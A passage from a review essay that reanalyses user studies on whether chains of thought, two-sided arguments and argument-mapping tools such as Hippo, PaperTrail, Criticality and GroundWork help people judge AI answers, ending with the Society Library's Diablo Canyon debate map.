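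The researchers didn't test the formats on the same tasks either. For the general-knowledge questions, they planted errors only in the subproblem and template versions. The 95.5% for the chain of thought therefore comes from arithmetic and logic alone, while the subproblem score includes factual errors that students had to check against background passages. Each format also had its own prompt, so the solutions differed in length and wording as well as structure, as Lim and colleagues acknowledge.

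They also stress that students preferred formats that served them worse. This is only partly true of subproblems, which students preferred to the chain of thought for locating errors, by 13 votes to 10, but not for detecting them, by 9 to 16. Students favored subproblems more clearly, by 16 votes to 6, as the format that best helped them evaluate a solution critically instead of accepting it. Those students may have been right that subproblems made them more critical. If the false alarms were not due to chance, subproblems also made them more critical of sound solutions.

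None of the six formats is an argument map. Subproblems show the order in which to answer questions, but not which answers support which. The memory-wipe argument would look like this:

> The model keeps no lasting memory, and a being with no lasting memory has no future to lose, so ending the model harms no one.

The gap between a lost future and harm is as hard to see here as in the original paragraph. In another part of the experiment, students had to pick the step that introduced an important supporting fact or rule. With subproblems, they agreed with one another barely more than they would by chance (0.05 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and agreement was about as low with the chain of thought (0.07). Yet 11 students voted for subproblems as the best format for seeing how the steps relate, and only 6 voted for the chain of thought. Breaking up the text seems to have given some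 of them a sense of structure without showing them which steps supported which. An argument map draws those connections, so it might work better, but this experiment can't show whether it does.

### Arguments for and against

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how seeing objections affects readers. They wanted readers who could follow an explanation but couldn't work out the answer themselves, so they recruited people who had finished high school and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight AI answers, four of them right, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

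There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the model's answer. Each of the other groups also saw either the model's raw reasoning, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, whereas over-trust is the share of wrong answers that people accepted.

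| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (over-trust) | False trust | Correct judgements overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |

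In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the raw reasoning judged as many answers correctly (60.4%) as people who saw two-sided explanations, and their false trust was only one point higher. These figures contradict the paper's conclusion that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The paper's table also shows the highest false trust among people who saw no explanation, although the text states that raw reasoning and one-sided arguments increased false trust compared with no explanation.

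Compared with raw reasoning, the two-sided explanations lowered people's acceptance rates for both wrong and right answers by about 7 percentage points. They made people more cautious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The added caution is useful when the AI is wrong half the time, as it was here. With a model that is rarely wrong, the same shift would make people reject far more additional right answers than wrong ones.

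The objections look more useful when compared with the one-sided argument. People who saw both sides accepted wrong answers 11 percentage points less often than people who saw only the one-sided argument, and right answers only 6 points less often. But each group judged only about a hundred wrong answers, so differences of 7 points would be common even if the explanations had no effect, and 11 points is suggestive at best. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for these figures.

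The results also varied with how well people thought they knew the problem. Those who thought they might solve it given more time did best with two-sided explanations, at 64.0% correct against 47.4% with no explanation. Those who said they couldn't solve it did slightly better with raw reasoning than with two-sided explanations (58.9% against 56.7%). People who said they immediately knew the answer did worst with two-sided explanations, at 61.5%, and best with no explanation, at 80.0%. Perhaps the objections led some of them to abandon correct judgements. This group was probably small, though, since the researchers had recruited people unlikely to know the answers.

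The quality of the objections may explain why they didn't help more. The researchers prompted a model for reasons why each answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect, whether or not the answer contained an error. In their printed example, the AI's answer to an integral is right, and one objection is that the result would be different if part of the integral were worked out as −1 instead of 1. The same kind of objection could be made to any calculation, and it gives no reason to think that the AI made the mistake. If the objections to wrong answers were equally vague, they would make readers more reluctant to accept any answer, which is roughly how these readers differed from those who saw the raw reasoning.

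People were also poor judges of which explanations described the model's thinking. They said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, against 56.5% for the raw reasoning, even though a different model had written the one-sided argument after the answer existed. People seemed to find an explanation helpful largely because it convinced them. When they found the raw reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged only 55.8% of the answers correctly, compared with 35.6% accepted and 66.7% judged correctly when they didn't.

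### What else makes an explanation convincing

The mere presence of an explanation can raise trust, warranted or not. Kim, Vaughan and Liao (2025) note that earlier researchers found this in many settings. According to Palod and colleagues, Kim and colleagues' experiment found that explanations from language models made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones.

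*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 559 people solved ten LSAT-style reasoning problems with an AI's help. Summaries of the model's reasoning made people trust it more but didn't improve their performance. People performed worse with long, unedited reasoning from an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) than with the answer alone. In every condition, they overestimated how well they had done, and the analysis linked this more to how pleasant they found the interaction than to how much they trusted the AI. A neat argument map could have the same effect if people find it pleasant to use.

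The raw reasoning in the science experiment also came from an open-weight model, DeepSeek R1, but it seemed to help there. This may be because people who can't solve an integral have little else to go on, whereas people who can solve an LSAT-style problem on their own lose time and attention to pages of machine reasoning.

In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied which features of a rationale affect trust. They showed 68 people AI answers to factual questions, each with a sound or a flawed rationale. Some rationales ended with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. The rationale appeared immediately, after a short delay, or when the reader clicked a button.

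People accepted 94% of answers with sound rationales and 86% of those with flawed ones. This gap is weak evidence that people caught wrong answers, because in the printed example the AI correctly answers that Miami is not on the American West Coast in both cases. The flawed rationale places Miami first in California and then on the Atlantic. Someone who rejects the answer for this reason has spotted bad reasoning but wrongly concluded that the answer is false, which is the kind of under-trust Fok and Weld warned about. Most people also know where Miami is, so they would accept the answer whatever the rationale.

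The sentence about confidence had at least as much effect as the flaw. People accepted 96% of answers when the AI said it was confident, 91% when it said nothing about its confidence, and 84% when it expressed doubt. Maps that put a score on each box risk a similar effect, since readers may respond to 0.85 beside a claim much as they do to "I feel very certain", regardless of how the number was produced.

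The timing of the rationale made no significant difference, although with 22 or 23 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Sun and colleagues report that participants wanted separate facts and steps they could check one at a time, instead of a narrative. The researchers call this a "logic map", but a numbered list would also provide it.

### Do these results conflict with the diagram experiments?

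In *Graphionale*, argument maps reduced over-trust on verbal puzzles, and Zhou and colleagues found that students checked school mathematics better with an interactive graph than with plain text. Set beside the finding that plain chains of thought beat more structured formats, these results look contradictory. But the experiments made quite different comparisons:

| Experiment | More structured format | Compared with | Same reasoning in both? | Share of reasoning that was sound |
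|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Graphionale* | Argument map | Text with headings and bullet points | Yes | 10 in 15 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Interactive graph | Plain paragraphs | Yes | 1 in 10 |
| Lim and colleagues | Subproblems, plan or template | Chain of thought | No | About half, for most formats |

The two diagram experiments kept the reasoning the same and changed only how it looked, whereas in the text experiment the reasoning also differed between formats. A template solution may be harder to check because it contains more abstract material, and drawing that material as a diagram wouldn't remove it. So the poor results for plans and templates are weak evidence about what happens when someone maps an existing argument.

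The different shares of sound reasoning explain more of the gap. False alarms had little effect on accuracy in the mathematics experiment because each student saw only one sound solution. If the interactive graph had raised false alarms by 13 points, the difference between subproblems and the chain of thought, this would have lowered its accuracy by only 1.3 points. With equal numbers of sound and flawed solutions, the drop would have been 6.5 points, more than half of the graph's 12-point lead over plain text.

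*Graphionale* included enough sound reasoning to measure under-trust. On verbal puzzles, maps reduced over-trust with no clear rise in under-trust. This result is better than general suspicion would produce, and it is the best evidence that a map can do something that splitting up text does not. But overall judgement barely improved, so the conflict with the text experiment is smaller than it appears from the headline results.

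The science experiment differs from all three because its readers mostly couldn't check the reasoning. A reader of a scheduling puzzle can compare each box with the clues, but someone who has never learned to integrate can only judge whether the working looks competent, and a one-sided argument often does. Fok and Weld's account predicts that explanations will help readers who can check the reasoning and do little for those who can't, which fits the results reasonably well.

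People in *Graphionale* also gave their own answer before they saw the AI's reasoning. In the science experiment, only people who said they immediately knew the answer gave one first. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that asking people for their own reasoning first may correct their overconfidence better than showing them more of the model's reasoning. If so, some of the benefit credited to maps may depend on this step, and that part would disappear in a chat window that shows the answer and the map together.

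### Maps that show only support

A map with only supporting reasons contains the same kind of material as one-sided prose. Without the amnesia objection, for instance, the memory-wipe map contains only two premises and the conclusion they support. A system that doesn't allow lines of opposition, like the pilot version of *Graphionale*, can produce only maps of this kind. Such a map may persuade people much as one-sided prose does, and it may persuade them more if they take the tidy layout as a sign that somebody has considered the whole argument.

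It is also possible that the boxes would help readers notice what is missing. The existing experiments can't settle this, because the text experiments had no maps and the main map experiment always allowed objections. Researchers could test it by giving four groups the same argument, as a map or as text, with or without its objections. That would show whether the diagram or the objections help readers, or whether they help only in combination.

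Requiring a model to add objections is unlikely to be enough. A model told to find something wrong with claim 2 could write "This claim might rest on a mistaken view of memory", which applies to almost any claim about memory and gives the reader nothing to check. The amnesia objection is more useful because it identifies a kind of person for whom claim 2 seems false, so a reader can consider that case and decide whether the claim holds. A map would show both objections in identical boxes.

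The prompt in the science experiment gave the model no way to report that it had found nothing wrong. A mapping tool could allow this by writing "searched for objections, found none" where an objection would go. The search might still have missed something, but a reader could distinguish that map from one made without a search.

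## Reports from people using map tools in their work

People use map tools at work to make business decisions, revise papers and prepare legal cases. The right answer in these tasks is usually unknown, so researchers can't count how often a map leads people to it, as they can with puzzles that have known answers. Studies of this kind of use are small and rely heavily on what people say about the tools. They show how people use a map, but rarely whether it improves their judgment.

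### More control, but not clearly more caution

*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Hippo, a tool that displays a model's chain of thought as a tree of topics and subtopics, which grows while the user watches. Users can add, rewrite or delete any part of the tree. It pauses to prompt them for missing information, such as their budget for a trip. The model then writes its answer from the edited reasoning. The tree isn't an argument map, because its lines only connect topics to subtopics.

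Sixteen people, all regular chatbot users, tried Hippo and a plain-text version of the reasoning that they could also edit. They asked about everyday dilemmas, such as whether to step in when ageing parents can no longer manage their money but refuse help. Afterwards they rated each version on seven-point scales:

| What people rated | Plain text | Hippo | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
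| Making sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | 0.004 |
| Awareness of assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| Confidence in their own decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| Satisfaction with the answer | 5.50 | 6.06 | 0.147 |
| Caution when reading the answer | 3.56 | 4.31 | 0.267 |

People felt more aware of the model's assumptions, but the study didn't test whether they could name any. They also felt more confident, which is good only if their decisions were better, and the study couldn't check that because the dilemmas have no agreed answers. Seven people felt more cautious when they used Hippo, and seven felt less cautious. One person who felt less cautious explained that after working through the reasoning, they trusted the answer to reflect their feedback, so people may be less inclined to check an answer they helped shape.

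The sense of control may not come entirely from the tree. Pang and colleagues attribute some of it to Hippo's questions, which the plain-text version lacked. An ordinary chatbot could include the same questions without drawing a tree.

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, measured what people did as well as how they felt. Their tool splits an AI answer and the papers behind it into claims, then matches them. It lists the papers' relevant claims on cards, teal for those the answer includes and red for those it omits. Clicking on a claim in the answer brings up the matching claim and its evidence. This helps a reader check individual claims, but it doesn't show whether the claims together support the conclusion.

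Twenty-six NASA scientists and engineers each edited two AI-written drafts. One draft compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the other defended one of those papers against likely criticism. Each person used PaperTrail for one draft and ordinary source citations for the other.

| Measure | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model, out of 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
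| Similarity of the edited text to the draft (1 means no edits) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
| Confidence in the edits and final text, out of 7 | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.525 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |

Participants' trust fell, but they edited the drafts no more than before. Martin-Boyle and colleagues call this a gap between trust and behaviour. Time pressure probably explains part of it, since the researchers suggested 20 minutes per task and the system took about 90 seconds to answer a new question. More than half the participants mentioned the lack of time, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". The researchers also excluded 12 other people who finished the study, some because the delays had kept them from engaging with the information at all.

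The amount of editing is an imperfect measure of checking, though. Someone who checked every claim and found the draft accurate would have no reason to change it. The study didn't score the edited texts for accuracy, so it can't show whether people left mistakes in.

The fall in trust is also hard to interpret because, with both tools, people who found the interface easier to use trusted the model more (the correlation was 0.74 with citations and 0.73 with PaperTrail). Some of the lost trust may therefore come from irritation with a slow and crowded screen.

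### What professionals ask for

Before designing their tool, Chang, Srinivasan and Palani (2026), in *Criticality*, interviewed five people who make or influence business decisions in banking, marketing, consulting, construction and finance. They had four main complaints about chatbots:

- Getting the model to understand the task took too many rounds of prompting. As one of them put it, "Solving the wrong problem faster is still the wrong problem."
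- Citations pointed to a whole report when people wanted the exact table or figure.
- Answers were long and hard to follow. One person compared them to scribbled notes.
- Assumptions and alternatives stayed hidden. One person wanted to know where an estimate of 34–42% had come from, and whether the model had made it up.

An argument map would directly address only the last complaint. Clarifying questions, precise citations and shorter answers would help with the others, and none of these requires a diagram.

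Criticality takes the user through eight stages, including the goal, assumptions, points of view, a table comparing the options, and the likely consequences. The user can correct each stage before the model writes the next. A bar beside each assumption shows how much of the uploaded report supports or contradicts it. The tool switches off poorly supported assumptions by default, but the user can turn them back on. Nine coloured icons show each stage's ratings on qualities such as clarity, logic and fairness.

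Thirteen people then made two decisions based on documents, one with Criticality and one with ChatGPT 5 Pro, and wrote a rationale for each. Raters who didn't know which tool a person had used judged the Criticality rationales better. This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring the quality of people's judgment, and a blind rating is much better evidence than asking people how they felt. But people can write a good rationale for a bad decision. Criticality also writes its own summary of the recommendation, trade-offs and evidence. If participants borrowed from it, the raters were partly grading the tool's writing.

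Four of the five professionals wanted the tool to recommend specific improvements. One preferred questions that would prompt deeper thought, and nobody wanted it to challenge them, which they called "confrontational". Criticality therefore has a button that rewrites a weak passage. The system then rates the new version and may turn its icon green, but this shows only that the system gave its own rewrite a good rating. The button is convenient, but it also lets users skip the thinking that the tool is supposed to encourage.

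The experts who saw *GroundWork* were warier of delegating the work. This system extracts claims, evidence and the other parts of Toulmin's scheme from a set of documents and lets users arrange them on a workbench. The model can suggest additions to the argument, but only those the user accepts are included. The researchers demonstrated the system to a data analyst, a start-up executive, a lawyer and an immunologist in video calls of about an hour each. The experts commented on the demonstration but didn't use the system for their own work, and the study didn't compare it with another tool.

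The lawyer, the analyst and the executive all recognised the parts of an argument but put them together in different orders. The lawyer usually starts with a claim and looks for law that bears on it, while the analyst collects evidence before forming a conclusion. The executive does both. A tool that insists on one order would therefore hinder at least one of them. The analyst worried more about losing understanding, because they learn the material by sorting through documents. A finished map could save them hours but leave them knowing less, much as a student who reads a map misses the practice of building one.

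The experts also pointed out that two pieces of evidence can play the same role in an argument but deserve very different weight. A supreme court ruling outweighs any number of lower court rulings. The immunologist gives little weight to papers that haven't been peer reviewed, and the analyst has to notice when a diagram is seven years older than the text it accompanies.

One of the paper's worked examples shows how counting the items for and against a claim can mislead. A researcher asks whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients, and the map shows 16 items in favour and 4 against. But 12 of the 16 come from studies in mice, and the trial in patients found no extra benefit. The argument for the drug assumes that results in mice carry over to people, but none of the papers states this. GroundWork adds this assumption to the map and marks it as inferred, so the researcher can see where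 to object.

### Editing and hiding detail

People don't necessarily correct a map that is easy to edit. Everyone who used Hippo answered its questions and added or regenerated something, but they rarely edited anything without being prompted. One participant said the reasoning made sense, so there was nothing to change. Another described a friend's tendency to gaslight people, and the model's advice then took this into account. Adding a fact like this makes an answer more relevant, but it doesn't test the reasoning. Sliders on maps with computed strengths don't ensure correction either, since a reader has to suspect a claim before lowering its score.

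More prompts would probably produce more edits, but people tire of them. One Hippo user felt that a model that needed so much confirmation couldn't be very good. A neuroscientist was using Hippo for a real question about memory when it stopped to ask for help because the model was "a bit fuzzy" on a mechanism. The neuroscientist wanted to learn about the subject and didn't feel like giving input.

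Designers often try to reduce clutter by hiding detail until the reader asks for it. Hippo lets users fold a branch into a short summary, but nobody in the main study did this while the tree was growing, and only three did afterwards. Several participants said they wanted to see every step. By contrast, a financial analyst who later used Hippo to assess a company acquisition folded each branch as soon as it was complete. One participant suggested showing the main topics first and letting users open the ones they cared about.

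That might have helped PaperTrail's users too. One said the screen was cluttered on a small laptop, where the panels showed only a line or two at a time. Martin-Boyle and colleagues now suggest starting with something simpler, such as a bar showing how many of the relevant claims an answer covers, and offering the full list on request.

Hiding detail can also hide flaws in an argument. If a reader folded everything below claim 2 on the memory-wipe map, the amnesia objection would disappear and claim 2 would look unchallenged. A short label on the folded box, such as "1 objection", would show that the claim has been challenged. When the user zooms out, GroundWork replaces boxes with plain shapes, which show an argument's size but not its content.

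People also vary in how much they want to read. Eleven of Hippo's 16 participants said they rarely or never looked at a model's reasoning in their normal chatbot use. These people would have to find a map worth opening, and a study that puts one in front of them can't show whether they would open it on their own.

### When only the developers have used it

Self-reports are good evidence of what annoys people and whether they would use a tool again, but they can't establish that people found more mistakes or made better decisions. In *Graphionale*, for instance, people disliked the maps that helped them and liked the ones that didn't.

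Developers' accounts are even weaker evidence, because the developer chooses the example and decides how the user responds. In *Guided Sensemaking*, Bhatia, Parent and colleagues (2026) describe a system for classroom debates in which AI agents question students about their drafts, map each student's argument and merge these maps into one for the whole class. They write that participants develop more explicit and better-structured arguments, but they illustrate this with an imagined student and leave testing for future work.

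Their example doesn't show the system working well. The student writes that collaborative documents "can be very confusing", especially large spreadsheets. The map changes this to the claim that collaborative editing is confusing and gives the reason as "Increased confusion due to information overload". This claim is broader than the student's, and the reason partly repeats it. A real student might object to the change or accept it because it looks tidier than the original. Only a study with real students could show which is more common.

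### The nuclear plant map

The Society Library, the nonprofit that Joyce runs, makes much larger maps. You Are Not So Smart's *How one organization is attempting to end analysis paralysis* (2024), which introduces a podcast interview with Joyce, says the aim is to turn public debates into something that a person or committee can use to make better decisions. The Society Library's best-known map covers the debate over Diablo Canyon, California's last working nuclear power plant. Researchers went through more than 5,000 sources, from seismic safety hearings to activists' TikToks, and extracted 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence by hand.

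Joyce estimates that the work took roughly 8,000 hours, or about four years for one person working full time. That comes to about 80 minutes per item on the map, including the time spent finding and reading sources. The map was still messy and incomplete when the grant ran out.

Joyce says the organisation now uses AI to build maps ten times the size. At the old rate, a map that big would take one person about 40 years, so automation makes possible maps that nobody could have paid people to build. Joyce doesn't say how many hours the new maps take or how accurate they are.

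Automation does much less to reduce reading time. At ten seconds per item, reading the Diablo Canyon map would take about 16 hours, and a map ten times larger would take four working weeks. If comparing each item with its source took two minutes, checking the original map would take about 195 hours and checking the larger one about a working year. A person who makes a map by hand does some of this checking along the way, because they have to read a source to extract a claim from it. When a model extracts the claims, someone has to check them separately or trust the model.

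Software can't display the whole Diablo Canyon map at once, so readers have to work through it in parts. An objection in one part may undermine a claim in another, and a reader who sees only the claim can't tell that the objection exists. Search and filters help people who know what to look for, but the readers who most need a map may not know which objections to search for.

Joyce's answer is to give a council member who has to vote tomorrow a shorter report or decision-making model drawn from the map, and to keep the map available as a record of the research. The council member is then relying on a summary again, and the map helps catch errors in it only if somebody has time to check the summary against the map. Joyce lists a mediator who helps cities with ballot decisions, a senator and OpenAI's policy team among those who have asked for the organisation's help. These requests show that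 there is demand for such work, but not that it has improved anyone's decisions.
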